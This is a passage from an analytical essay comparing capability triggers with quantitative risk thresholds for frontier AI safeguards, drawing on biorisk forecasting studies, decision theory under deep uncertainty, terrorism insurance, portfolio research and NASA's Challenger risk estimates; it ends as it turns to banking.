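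The formula for biological attacks from the opening section shows how this could work. If the limit stays at one in 10,000 a year and two groups again try each year, a model without safeguards reaches the limit when its help raises each group's chance of success by one in 20,000. The developer then needs its first safeguards. If these stop nine groups out of ten, the model can raise the chance of success by one in 2,000 before the developer needs stronger ones. If the safeguards stop 99 groups out of 100, it can raise the chance by one in 200. The developer can now explain why each trigger is where it is, and critics can dispute the number of groups or the strength of the safeguards separately.

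No practical trial with volunteers could detect an increase of one in 20,000, so someone has to judge which test results correspond to it. Researchers have begun asking experts to make this link. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters estimated the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* gives 2028 as the forecast year. The median specialist put the risk at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI models reached several capabilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. Taken at face value, the increase of 1.2 percentage points is 120 times the limit of one in 10,000. A regulator who believed it would want safeguards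 in place well before models reached those capabilities.

GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* goes further and converts test results into estimated deaths per year from epidemics started by lone attackers. Six subject experts and five superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records) gave their own estimates as a check. The report calls for better evidence for its assumptions. Both studies show that people can put a number on a capability trigger, though a poor record of similar events makes it hard to tell how accurate the number is.

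Koessler and colleagues give several reasons for setting risk thresholds. These thresholds set a limit on the harm itself, so a developer is less likely to spend effort on a harmless capability. Regulators can use the same units for cyberattacks and biological weapons, and can see whether they are much stricter about one than the other. As with triggers, fixing the limit in advance leaves less room for argument afterwards. Finally, the regulator doesn't have to prescribe particular safeguards, so developers are free to find cheaper or better ones.

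Numeric risk estimates could also lead to looser rules. When Koessler and colleagues wrote in 2024, companies seemed to mostly consider whether a capability could lead to disaster, not how likely that was. Some capability triggers might therefore be too strict, for instance if attackers couldn't get access to the model or society had improved its defences.

The first drawback the authors weigh against these advantages is that the risk is hard to estimate. One reason they give is that companies know what their models can do and how people use them, but governments have the intelligence on potential attackers. AI also has so many uses that regulators would have to decide which of its effects a developer should answer for.

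A risk threshold may also encourage artificially low estimates, because a company could release its model only if the estimate was low enough. One proposal is for regulators to check the estimates or require outside assessors. Separate assessors could also estimate the risk for separate steps of an attack, so that none of them controls the final number.

People would also have to agree on the limit. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey of limits on accidents that kill 1,000 people. British regulators considered a probability above one in 10,000 a year unacceptable for the transport of dangerous substances, while the Swiss limit for fixed installations and tunnels was one in a billion. A developer that borrowed its limit from another industry could therefore choose between limits that differ by a factor of 100,000.

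To estimate how much risk a new model adds, the developer also needs a baseline, such as the risk without any AI or the risk with the models already available. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that developers use different baselines. If each company counts its rivals' models in the baseline, each can find that its own model adds little risk, even while the total risk grows.

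Because of these problems, Koessler and colleagues want risk thresholds to inform decisions rather than settle them, at least until estimates improve. If the estimated risk crossed a threshold, the company might have to notify its board or a regulator, or run more tests. It could even keep a trigger that an estimate suggested was too high, if it had good reason to distrust the estimate.

The most immediate objection is that any error in the risk model carries over to the triggers derived from it. In the example above, if 20 groups tried each year instead of two, every trigger would have to be ten times lower. Defenders of capability triggers might prefer a plain description, such as a model that can coach a novice, to a threshold that looks exact because someone calculated it. But whoever chooses the description still has to decide what level of capability it sets, and the number of attackers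 affects the danger whether or not the calculation includes it. Both sides would act on capabilities for now, so their remaining disagreement is about whether developers should write down the estimate behind the trigger.

### How far quantitative modelling has come

The middle position depends on risk models good enough to place a trigger. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 22 experts and finds no consensus on the best current methods. It compares two leading proposals.

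One proposal is to estimate risk using attack scenarios. For each scenario, analysts estimate how often attacks begin, how likely they are to succeed at each step, and how much damage they do. They start with historical data, then ask experts how far a model's test scores should change each estimate. A computer draws many combinations of values from the experts' ranges and produces a range of expected yearly damage. Researchers have applied this method to AI-assisted cyberattacks and found that AI increased the risk across the types they modelled, for reasons that varied by type.

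The other proposal uses a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked variables in which the probability of each depends on those that feed into it. The network includes defences as well as attackers' abilities, and it calculates the probability that a threat exceeds a set limit. This suits a regulator who wants a number that triggers an audit or a pause. But the network can't easily represent attackers and defenders reacting to each other, and experts must estimate many of the probabilities from little data.

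Most current models treat their inputs as independent, which can badly distort the result. Suppose an attack has two steps and one attacker in ten can complete each. If success at one step is unrelated to success at the other, one attacker in 100 completes both. If the same attackers succeed at both, the figure is one in ten. Jackson and colleagues expect AI abilities to be highly correlated across the steps of an attack, because an AI that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it. Modelling these correlations takes a lot of work, since five inputs have ten possible pairs and ten inputs have 45.

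A more basic problem is that nobody has checked these models against real catastrophes, because the catastrophes have not happened. Analysts can test parts of a model, for example by comparing its estimate for one step with the results of a trial in which novices try that step with AI help. They can also vary the inputs to see which ones change the answer most. These checks can expose a bad model but can't show that the final probability is right.

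The workshop participants also suggested that many current methods give something like a lower bound on the risk, because analysts can model only some of the ways harm could occur. This is a serious problem for a risk threshold. If analysts have covered only half the risk and the result is just below the threshold, the true risk is nearly twice the threshold. Such estimates are better suited to comparing safeguards, since two models can give different figures for the total damage and still show the same safeguard preventing more of it.

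Several people who developed the two methods helped write the paper, and they have little reason to exaggerate the methods' weaknesses. The paper still recommends that developers use quantitative models, partly because building one forces people to state their assumptions. It proposes recording each assumption and the evidence for it, and revising the model when a more capable AI system or a new kind of attack makes an assumption doubtful. That would meet much of Barnett and Thiergart's demand for disclosure even if the final probability remained too uncertain to use.

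Defenders of triggers can accept all of this and still conclude that the numbers aren't ready to be used in decisions. Jackson and colleagues reply that capability tests don't measure risk either, and can't show whether safeguards are in proportion to the danger. But their own evidence supports publishing risk models more strongly than it supports letting a risk model's output overrule a trigger.

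### Lessons from terrorism insurance

In the autumn of 2001, many people considered terrorism impossible to insure. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) argues that the US government's response is a model for AI. A law passed in 2002 requires certain insurers to offer terrorism cover, and the government pays most of the losses above a threshold. Since 2016, the Treasury has also run a yearly exercise in which it describes an imaginary attack in detail and asks insurers how much the attack would cost them. All but small insurers have had to take part since 2017.

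In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a hijacked cargo plane into data centres in Virginia while others attack a large cloud-computing provider. Insurers estimate the property damage, lost business and injury claims. The whole terrorism insurance programme costs the US government between $4 million and $7 million a year to run, and the country now has a thriving market in terrorism cover. Carpenter and colleagues want a similar exercise for AI catastrophes. They think it would also calm exaggerated fears, because insurers are used to estimating losses with their own money at stake.

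The exercise shows that experts can put numbers on events that have never happened, but the insurers estimate the loss if the attack occurs, not its probability. In the break-even formula, they supply *H* and leave *p* unknown. The modelled loss from one attack on nuclear power plants was more than $240 billion. If an AI catastrophe cost that much, the break-even probability for the $10 million safeguards would fall to about one in 21,600. The insurers would not have estimated whether the real risk was higher or lower than that. Because the government has promised to cover extreme losses, the market's success is also weak evidence that insurers can price the worst cases.

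*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025), an earlier theoretical paper, proposes a way to supply the missing probability. One group writes detailed scenarios, and a separate group of insurance specialists estimates how likely each one is and what it would cost. In the simplest version of the model, catastrophes arrive at random at a steady average rate, so the expected yearly loss is that rate multiplied by the average loss. Repeating the exercise would gradually identify catastrophes that nobody had imagined, so that analysts could discuss and prepare for them. But *Dark Speculation* accepts that many AI harms are still impossible to list, and that probabilities lose much of their meaning when people don't know what the possible outcomes are.

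Defenders of triggers can point out that insurers themselves are retreating from AI. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that insurers lack the data on the frequency and size of losses that they need to set prices. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, even with many real attacks to learn from. CSIS proposes a federal database of AI incidents, which would help insurers price the more common harms. But it would contain few, if any, catastrophes of the size that developers design their triggers to prevent.

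## Choosing a rule when the probabilities are unknown

A developer that can't put a probability on a catastrophe still has to decide whether to add safeguards. Economists usually advise weighting each possible loss by its probability and choosing the option with the smallest expected loss. This requires knowing the probabilities, so statisticians and economists have, since the 1940s, proposed rules that need less information. Whether these rules support capability triggers depends on what a developer must know to apply them.

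The safeguards in the earlier break-even example cost $10 million a year and remove 90% of the risk of a $100 billion catastrophe. A developer that minimizes expected loss will add them if it estimates the yearly risk at more than one in 9,000.

### Planning for the worst case

The statistician Abraham Wald proposed the maximin rule in 1945. A person following it compares the worst possible result of each option and chooses the option whose worst result is least bad. Sniedovich (2007), in *The Art and Science of Modeling Decision-Making Under Severe Uncertainty*, illustrates the rule with a person who may open only one of four envelopes of money. The first contains $201 or $202, the second contains $200, and the third contains between $10 and $786. The fourth contains either $2 or one of several sums between about $100,000 and $500 million. Maximin selects the first envelope because its lowest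 possible amount, $201, is higher than that of any other. Most people would probably gamble on the $500 million. Sniedovich calls the rule extremely conservative and warns that it can lead to very expensive overprotection.

Maximin can also lead to too little protection. The safeguards in the example don't remove the whole risk, so in the worst case the developer pays for them and the catastrophe still happens, for a total loss of $100.01 billion. Without them, the worst case is a loss of $100 billion. A developer that applied maximin to the final outcomes would therefore leave these safeguards off, along with any others that cost money and might fail.

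In 1989 the decision theorists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a rule called maxmin expected utility, which avoids this result. The chooser is cautious about the probabilities instead of the outcomes. They list every probability they consider reasonable, calculate each option's expected result under each one, and judge the option by its worst expected result. Suppose the developer thinks the yearly risk without safeguards is somewhere between one in a million and one in 100. The expected loss is then at most $1 billion a year without the safeguards and at most $110 million with them, so the developer adds them.

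### Keeping regret small

In the early 1950s the statistician Leonard Savage set out the minimax regret rule, under which the chooser takes the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. Regret is the difference between the loss an option brings and the loss the best option would have brought in the same circumstances. In the envelope example, someone following this rule opens the envelope that might contain $500 million. If it contains only $2, they have missed at most $784, whereas opening another envelope could mean missing almost $500 million.

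A developer that applies the rule to final outcomes will also add the safeguards. If it leaves them off, it may regret a $100 billion loss that it could have prevented, whereas if it adds them, the most it can regret is wasting $10 million. But the same reasoning would justify spending up to $50 billion a year on safeguards, even if the chance of a catastrophe were one in a trillion. To get sensible answers, the developer has to use some information about probability.

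It can do this by calculating the regret from expected losses over a range of probabilities. *Regret-based budgeted decision rules under severe uncertainty* (2024) develops rules of this kind, under which people compare two options by the most they could expect to gain from switching. For a range from one in a million to one in 100, the figures in millions of dollars a year are:

| Yearly risk without safeguards | Expected loss without them | Expected loss with them | Regret from going without | Regret from adding them |
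|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 0.1 | 10.01 | 0 | 9.91 |
| 1 in 100 | 1,000 | 110 | 890 | 0 |

The largest regret is $890 million without the safeguards and $9.91 million with them, so the developer should add them. The losses change steadily with the probability, so the largest regret for each choice occurs at one end of the probability range.

Now suppose the developer believes the risk can't be higher than one in 10,000. At that upper limit, the expected loss is $10 million without the safeguards and $11 million with them. Going without them is then better at every probability in the range, so the developer leaves them off under both minimax regret and maxmin expected utility. The developer doesn't need a single probability estimate to reach this result, but it does need a range, and the result depends on the range's upper limit.

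For two options like these, some algebra shows how much depends on the range. Let *p*ₗ and *p*ₕ be its lower and upper ends, and *p∗* the break-even probability of one in 9,000. The largest regret from going without is *rH*(*p*ₕ − *p∗*), and the largest regret from adding the safeguards is *rH*(*p∗* − *p*ₗ). Under minimax regret, the developer should therefore add them when

(*p*ₗ + *p*ₕ) / 2 > *p∗*.

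Under minimax regret, the developer acts as if the probability were at the midpoint of the range, while under maxmin expected utility it acts as if the probability were at the top. If the range starts at one in a million, the developer adds the safeguards once the upper end passes about one in 4,500 under minimax regret, or one in 9,000 under maxmin expected utility.

This gives a capability trigger a fairly exact meaning. Suppose experts agree that the risk is below one in 10,000 if a model can't coach a novice through making a weapon, but they can't rule out a risk of one in 100 if it can. Under either rule, a developer would add the safeguards only once the model gained that ability. Anthropic's decision to switch on stricter protections in May 2025 followed roughly this reasoning. So decision theory can support a trigger, but only after someone has judged how the capability changes the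 range of plausible risks.

Groups have particular trouble choosing the range. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, observe that minimax regret can be undemocratic, because a view counts equally however many people hold it. If 99 experts put the risk below one in 10,000 and one insists that it might be one in 100, the group has to add the safeguards. Participants can also manipulate the result by misstating their views, and very unlikely disasters can lead to unreasonable decisions. The rule is also often difficult to calculate. *On the numerical approximation of minimax regret rules via fictitious play* (2025) reports that researchers have exact minimax regret rules for very few problems, and offers a way to approximate them.

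### Testing a plan against many futures

Lempert and colleagues proposed robust decision making partly to deal with these weaknesses. People using this method look for a robust choice, an option that does acceptably well across many plausible futures, even if it is not the best in any of them.

Analysts first list the available actions, the uncertainties outside the decision-maker's control, and the measures by which different people would judge success. They then write a computer program that calculates how any action would perform on those measures in any possible future, and run it for hundreds to millions of combinations. They calculate each plan's regret in each future and choose a candidate that seldom does badly. Next they search for futures in which the candidate fails, revise it, and test it again. When they can't remove the remaining failures, they work out how likely those futures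 would have to be for a different plan to be the better choice.

Lempert and colleagues demonstrated the method on economic growth and pollution in the twenty-first century. None of the fixed policies they tried did well across the whole range of futures. A strict near-term limit on emissions per unit of output worked better, but it was too expensive in futures with fast growth and slow progress in clean technology. The researchers then tried a plan called "Safety Valve", which kept the same limit but let governments relax it if the yearly cost rose above 1% of national income. They ran it through 2,278 futures and found high regret in 51, where the best alternative was a looser limit that governments enforced whatever the cost.

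The analysts then asked how likely the 51 bad futures would have to be to justify switching to the alternative. They found that policymakers should keep Safety Valve unless they thought each bad future was nearly ten times as likely as each of the remaining futures, which means about a 19% chance that one of the 51 would happen. Policymakers who couldn't agree on the probabilities of all 2,278 futures might still agree on whether that chance was above or below 19%.

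This last step is close to the break-even question that critics want developers to answer. Lempert and colleagues say their approach is consistent with Bayesian theory, the standard theory of reasoning with probabilities. They describe it as "inverting Bayesian practice" because people judge the probabilities last, and only where the choice depends on them.

The method still requires numeric models, and each of the 2,278 runs used exact values for growth, technology and the environment. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) applied minimax regret to climate policy by calculating how each candidate policy would perform in 100 versions of the world. Guarding against errors in the models required faster emissions cuts. Defenders of triggers can cite such work as a reason not to rely on a single best estimate, but it does little to justify deciding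 without estimates.

The analysts also have to decide which futures to include. Lempert and colleagues would rather include some impossible futures than leave out one that matters, since nobody tests the plan against the futures left out. In Safety Valve's worst future, pollution caused waves of epidemics in poorer countries whose leaders cared nothing about public health. The researchers expected that users of the method might discard such a perverse future, but pointed out that perverse futures sometimes happen. A developer could remove an inconvenient future, just as it could lower the top of a probability range.

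### Plans with signposts and triggers

Capability triggers closely resemble the triggers used in adaptive planning, which governments apply to problems such as rising seas. *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) describes a method in which planners choose "signposts", the information they will track, and set a "trigger", the critical value at which they will take an action specified in advance. For an AI developer, the signpost might be a model's score on a capability evaluation.

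The planners start with a clear definition of success and a set of scenarios. For each possible measure, such as a higher dike, they find the conditions under which it would no longer be good enough, called its adaptation tipping point. They then estimate when that point would arrive in each scenario. A rough estimate is enough, such as 50 years on average, 40 at the earliest and 60 at the latest. They link the measures into pathways, so that a new measure is ready when an old one is no longer good enough. Finally, they decide what to do now, what they can postpone, and what they must do to keep later options open.

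Haasnoot and colleagues tried the method on part of the lower Rhine Delta in the Netherlands. They defined success as no floods for 100 years, no harm to nature, and a freshwater shortage at most about once in ten years. In their scenarios, the sea rose by 35 to 85 centimetres by 2100 and the Dutch population either fell to 12 million or grew to 24 million. They concluded that the existing plan would probably be adequate for about 30 years and that modest improvements would add another ten. Some choices would rule out others. For example, if the government controlled flooding with large pumps and kept the main lake at its present level, it couldn't also store more water by raising the lake.

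The paper makes many simplifying assumptions and presents the case as an illustration and a first, tentative test, but the case still shows what planners need to know to set a trigger. The paper uses expert judgment and model results to estimate how much lake water people would need in average, dry and extremely dry years. Dutch law also expresses flood protection as a yearly probability, such as one in 1,250 for a critical water level. These planners therefore have numeric limits behind their triggers, much as Koessler and colleagues recommend for AI. They also have river records and years to respond, because the sea rises slowly, while an AI developer may have only months between one model and the next.

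Lempert and colleagues warn that policymakers sometimes "feign adaptivity" to delay a hard choice or leave it to somebody else. Haasnoot and colleagues' definition offers some protection against this because it requires a trigger to come with a specified action. Google DeepMind's framework doesn't fully meet that requirement, since it leaves some safeguards undecided.

### A noisy estimate and an imperfect test

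Adaptive planning shows how triggers can work, but not whether they work better than estimates. One way to compare the two is to suppose that the reader knows the true risk but the developer does not, and see how often each leads to the wrong decision.

Suppose the true yearly risk is one in 1,000, nine times the break-even probability. The developer should add the safeguards, which would cut its expected loss from $100 million to $20 million. But it has only an estimate of the risk. The estimate is right on average on a logarithmic scale, with a normally distributed error whose standard deviation is 1.5 orders of magnitude, so about a third of such estimates are too high or too low by a factor of more than 30. The true risk is 0.95 orders of magnitude above break-even, so the estimate falls below break-even about 26% of the time, and the developer then wrongly omits the safeguards. If the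 developer also biases its estimate downwards by a factor of ten, this happens about 51% of the time.

Another developer uses a capability trigger and a test that gives the wrong answer 10% of the time. If the trigger is set at the right capability, this developer fails to add safeguards only 10% of the time. But if the trigger is set so high that a model this dangerous falls below it, the developer adds safeguards only when the test is wrong.

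The opposite mistake is to add safeguards for a harmless model. If the true risk is one in 100,000, the expected loss is $1 million without safeguards and $10.1 million with them. The table gives the average loss in millions of dollars a year under both assumptions, including the cost of any safeguards.

| How the developer decides | True risk is 1 in 1,000 | True risk is 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
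| Honest but noisy estimate | 41 | 3.2 |
| Same estimate, shaded down tenfold | 61 | 1.8 |
| Trigger at the right capability | 28 | 1.9 |
| Trigger too high | 92 | 1.9 |
| Trigger too low | 28 | 9.2 |

With these figures, a well-placed trigger does better than an honest estimate in both cases. When the model is dangerous, though, a trigger set too high does worse than even the shaded estimate. Setting the trigger too low wastes several million dollars a year on a harmless model, while setting it too high costs an extra $64 million a year when the model is dangerous. A developer unsure where to put the trigger therefore has good reason to put it lower.

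The size of the trigger's advantage depends on the errors the example assumes. An estimate with a standard deviation of about 0.74 orders of magnitude, roughly a factor of 5.5, would also miss the danger only 10% of the time. The comparison assumes, too, that nobody skews the test results. The main difficulty is that "the right capability" means one at which the true risk is above break-even. Setting the trigger there requires some of the same knowledge that would have improved the developer's estimate.

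### Why simple rules sometimes do better

Statisticians have a general explanation for cases in which a crude rule beats a careful calculation. They divide the error of an estimate into bias, the amount by which it is wrong on average, and variance, which measures how much it changes with the particular data that the analysts happened to get. Leaving aside noise that no method can remove,

average squared error = bias² + variance.

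In the comparison above, the honest estimate has no bias and a variance of 1.5², or 2.25, in orders of magnitude, so its average squared error is 2.25. Someone who ignored the evidence and always named a figure ten times too low would have a bias of one order of magnitude and no variance, giving an average squared error of 1. The shaded estimate has both the bias and the variance, so its error is 3.25. A fixed rule that is somewhat wrong can therefore beat a flexible method that is right on average, if the data are poor enough.

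The best-known evidence comes from investing. In the standard method, an investor estimates the average return on each asset and how the returns vary together, then calculates the best mix. With 25 assets, the investor must estimate 25 average returns and 325 variances and covariances. In the simple alternative, the 1/N rule, the investor puts an equal share of the money into each asset and estimates nothing.

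DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009), in *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, compared 14 versions of the calculated approach with equal shares on seven sets of data. They judged each method on returns not used in its calculations, and none of the 14 was consistently better than equal shares. From simulations based on the US stock market, they concluded that the standard method would need about 3,000 months of data (250 years) to beat equal shares with 25 assets, and about 6,000 months (500 years) with 50.

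*The equally weighted portfolio still remains a challenging benchmark* (Gelmini and Uberti, 2024) repeated the study with data from the following two decades. Its results for US industries show the effect of variance clearly. Performance was measured by the Sharpe ratio, which divides the return above that of a safe investment by how much the return fluctuates. The standard method scored 0.55 on the data it was fitted to but only 0.06 on new data, compared with 0.22 for equal shares. On some datasets, however, more of the calculated methods beat equal shares than in the original study. On one of the six datasets, the standard method scored more than twice as high as equal shares on new data.

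Kritzman, Page and Turkington (2010), in *In Defense of Optimization*, argue that the inputs were at fault in the earlier studies, not the method. Those studies mostly predicted returns from a short recent period, which could lead an investor to expect cash to beat stocks just because it had done so over the past five years. Kritzman and colleagues instead used longer records or simple, plausible assumptions. They built more than 50,000 calculated portfolios from 13 data sets, and these usually did better than equal shares. Allen, Lizieri and Satchell (2019), in *In Defense of Portfolio Optimization*, similarly found that investors with even modest forecasting ability gain substantially from the calculated approach.

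*Why Naive 1/N Diversification Is Not So Naive* (Yuan and Zhou, 2024) helps explain why both results are possible. It shows that the usual calculated strategies fall short of the best achievable result when there are many assets and little data. In a market where one common factor drives returns and investors can spread the other risks, equal shares become the best choice as the number of assets grows. They do well there both because they happen to suit the market and because they avoid estimation errors.

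This research supports doubts about detailed estimates of AI risk. Investors have decades of monthly returns and still struggle to estimate a few hundred quantities, while analysts of AI catastrophes have no comparable record. But the reply by Kritzman and colleagues also applies, since a rough risk estimate based on sensible assumptions may be much better than a complicated one fitted to a few recent incidents. A developer could use that rough estimate to choose a capability trigger. Such a trigger is also less simple than equal shares, because the developer has to decide how much capability is too much, while an investor who splits money equally only has to choose the assets.

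### The Bayesian objection

Bayesians use probability to express how strongly a person believes something, so they can give a probability to an event that has never happened and revise it as evidence arrives. Savage, who set out the regret rule, also proved that anyone whose preferences meet certain consistency conditions acts as if they had probabilities and were maximizing expected utility. Lempert and colleagues accept that standard decision analysis is the only logically consistent basis for decisions when its assumptions hold, but they deny that those assumptions hold for long-term policy, where many people have to agree and nobody knows the likelihood of the most important events.

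A Bayesian can object that the alternative rules bring in probabilities that no one has examined. Under minimax regret, a developer with a range from one in a million to one in 100 acts as if the risk were at the midpoint, about one in 200. If asked directly, the developer might have rejected that figure as far too high. The figure is that high only because the developer could not rule out one in 100 and gave that number serious weight in its decision. On this view, the developer should say how plausible it finds the different parts of the range.

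The Bayesian can also object to the comparison between the noisy estimate and the test, because the developer in that example treated its estimate as exact, which no careful Bayesian would do. Suppose a developer's best guess is one in 100,000, but it sees a 5% chance that the true figure is one in 100. Its average probability is then 0.95 × 0.00001 + 0.05 × 0.01, or about one in 2,000. That is well above break-even, so the developer should add the safeguards even though its best guess is well below break-even.

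*Optimal Policy With Noisy Sufficient Statistics* (2026) gives a more general argument for such caution. It compares treating noisy estimates as exact with following a cautious Bayesian rule that allows for the noise. In two simple models, the cautious rule limits the worst-case loss, often to nearly the lowest level that any rule could guarantee, while treating the estimates as exact does not. The paper also describes conditions in which doing nothing is the only way to minimize the worst-case loss or regret. However, the cautious rule performs substantially better than doing nothing in most of the situations in the two models.

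People who work on deep uncertainty can reply that the developer needed a basis for its 5%. If it had put the chance that the higher figure was right at only 0.5%, its average would have been about one in 17,000 and it would have left the safeguards off. A full set of probabilities also requires many more judgments than a range does, and people can dispute each of them.

A Bayesian can still accept triggers. A company's staff may be bad at estimating small probabilities, or have reasons to skew them, and a Bayesian can take this into account when choosing a procedure for them. The table comparing estimates with triggers uses this kind of calculation to find which procedure has the lower average loss. The Bayesian objection therefore applies to the claim that triggers avoid judgments about probability, but not to the use of triggers.

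### Info-gap theory and the poor starting estimate

Yakov Ben-Haim, an Israeli engineer, proposed info-gap theory as a different way to work with an unreliable estimate. The decision-maker starts with a best estimate and a result that would be good enough. They work out how wrong the estimate could be before each option would fail to deliver that result, then choose the option that tolerates the largest error.

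Suppose the developer's best estimate of the risk is one in 100,000 and it wants to keep its expected loss below $50 million a year. Without the safeguards, it can do so until the risk reaches one in 2,000, or 50 times the estimate. With them, it can do so until the risk reaches one in 250, or 400 times the estimate. The developer adds the safeguards because they allow for a larger error, and it doesn't need to say how likely an error of any size is. But the decision depends on how much loss the developer considers acceptable. With a limit of $11 million, it would leave the safeguards out, because it could then stay within the limit until the risk reached 11 times the estimate, compared with ten times if it added them.

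Sniedovich proves that the theory's basic model is a special case of Wald's maximin, although Ben-Haim presented the theory as radically different from earlier approaches. In this model, the chooser looks for the worst case inside a region around the estimate and makes that region as large as possible. Sniedovich's more serious objection is that the theory checks how an option performs only near the estimate, which is likely to be badly wrong when uncertainty is severe. The theory would give the same answer however many possibilities lay further away.

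Sniedovich uses a choice between two investments to show the problem. If the estimated future values are 16 and 14 and the investor needs at least 10, the theory recommends putting 60% of the money into the first investment. If both estimates are 20, it recommends an even split, which tolerates almost twice as large an error. An investor who doesn't know which pair of estimates is closer to the truth has no reason to trust either answer. Supporters reply that, under certain conditions, the option that tolerates more error is also more likely to give an acceptable result, but someone still has to show that those conditions hold in a given case.

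The same criticism applies to a safety buffer around a capability trigger. The buffer protects a developer that set the trigger somewhat too high, but it doesn't help if the danger comes from a different ability or from many weak models working together, because the developer has looked for errors only near its first guess.

### Early attempts to apply the rules to frontier AI

Few people have tried these methods on the decisions that AI developers face. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* considers ordinary cost-benefit analysis a poor fit for highly uncertain dangers and mentions robust decision making as an alternative. But it calls the suitability of such techniques for frontier AI "largely untested". Much of the other work consists of proposals. *Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests generating thousands of scenarios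 and looking for policies that do well in almost all of them. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) recommends that governments design rules to hold up under several possible paths of AI progress.

Legal scholars have used a simpler worst-case argument. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) applies Sunstein's "Anti-Catastrophe Principle", which is meant for worst cases to which nobody can assign a probability, and concludes that it would justify regulating AI without conclusive evidence of an existential threat. This gives governments a reason to act, but developers can't use it to decide which capability should trigger which safeguard.

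*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) comes close to providing a regret table for a proposed treaty to halt progress towards superintelligence, listing the consequences of each possible mistake. Wrongly refusing to sign leads to human extinction. If governments wrongly halt development, their countries may lose the economic, military and medical benefits of frontier AI and fall behind any country that ignores the treaty. A government that compared only the sizes of these losses would sign no matter how unlikely it thought extinction was. As with the $50 billion safeguards, a government needs at least a range of probabilities to decide sensibly.

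A small example of robust decision making shows what such work could add. Suppose the analysts start with the earlier risk model for biological attacks and its invented values: two groups attempt an attack each year, 10% get past existing safeguards, and the AI model raises each group's chance of success by 0.05 percentage points. They then test each value at a tenth of its original size, unchanged, and at ten times its original size, which gives 27 possible futures. The developer is considering the same $10 million safeguards as before, and a successful attack would again cost $100 billion.

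In 17 of these futures, the developer would do better without the new safeguards, but the regret from adding them would never exceed $10 million a year. In the other ten, the regret from going without them would be between $80 million and almost $9 billion. The safeguards are therefore a robust choice, even though they are the best one in only a minority of the futures.

The developer can then ask, as Lempert and colleagues did about Safety Valve, how likely the bad futures would have to be to change the decision. If the futures within each group are equally likely, going without the safeguards makes sense only when the ten bad futures have a combined probability below about one in 200. People who couldn't agree on the yearly risk of an attack might still agree that this probability was above one in 200. But if the analysts decided that none of the three values could be higher than its starting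 point, the risk would never exceed one in 10,000. None of the ten bad futures would then remain, and the developer would leave the safeguards off.

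## Whether estimates or triggers are easier to bend

A developer that wants to avoid paying for safeguards can lower its estimate of the risk, or it can decide that its model falls just short of the trigger. Defenders of triggers say estimates are easier to bend, because a trigger is fixed in advance. AI companies have only a few years' experience with either method. Better evidence about estimates comes from spaceflight and banking, where investigators could compare the official numbers with what other informed people believed and with what later happened.

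### A thousandfold disagreement at NASA

On January 28, 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart soon after launch, killing all seven people on board. The physicist Richard Feynman wrote in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official report on the accident, that working engineers at NASA put the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew at roughly one in 100 per flight, while managers put it at one in 100,000. If the managers had been right, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

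The managers had evidence against their figure. A safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about one in 25. Feynman thought one in 50 was more reasonable after leaving out the early flights of new designs. He thought great care might bring the figure below one in 100, but that one in 1,000 was probably unattainable. NASA officials objected that those rockets had carried no crew, and that for a crewed vehicle the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman could not tell whether they meant that it was close to 1 or that it should be. NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights, about one in 68, before retiring them in 2011.

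Estimates for the shuttle's main engines varied similarly. Managers again gave a one in 100,000 chance of failure, and engineers at the company that built the engines gave one in 10,000. NASA's own engineers gave one in 300, while an independent engineer thought one or two in 100 was reasonable. The people with the most to lose from a high estimate gave the lowest ones, though four estimates are too few to prove that this was why. Feynman suggested that the managers might have wanted to reassure the government to protect their funding. He also thought they might have sincerely believed their figure, which would suggest terrible communication with their engineers.

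Feynman found that NASA had bent its fixed rules as well. NASA had apparently adopted the rule that an engine could be certified for a given running time only if two sample engines each ran for twice that time without failing. It later applied the rule to separate parts instead of whole engines. Then cracks appeared in some turbine blades, the earliest after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power. NASA set the limit for those blades at that same time, dropping the factor of two. Finally, although US aviation regulators counted a crack as a failure, officials argued that a blade had failed only if it broke, and by that definition no engine had ever failed.

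Something similar happened with the rubber seals whose failure caused the Challenger accident. On an earlier flight, hot gas had worn away one seal to a depth of a third of its radius. In an experiment, a seal had failed only when cut a full radius deep, so officials concluded that they had "a safety factor of three". But the engineers had designed the seals not to wear at all, so any wear was a sign that nobody fully understood how the seals behaved.

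In Feynman's account, NASA relaxed its criteria "subtly, and often with apparently logical arguments", because engineers could not meet the original ones in time for scheduled launches. An AI developer could relax a trigger in the same way by deciding, after a model has passed a test, that the test was too easy to count. Sometimes that would be correct, since developers need harder tests as models improve, so it is difficult to tell whether a revision is justified or merely convenient.

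### Banks that estimate their own risk

Banking is a closer comparison to AI developers, because regulators have let large banks estimate their own risks and have then used those estimates to decide how much capital the banks need. Capital is the part of a bank's funding that comes from its owners instead of depositors and lenders. The owners bear losses first, so a bank with more capital can survive larger losses. But capital is expensive, so banks have a reason to hold less of it.

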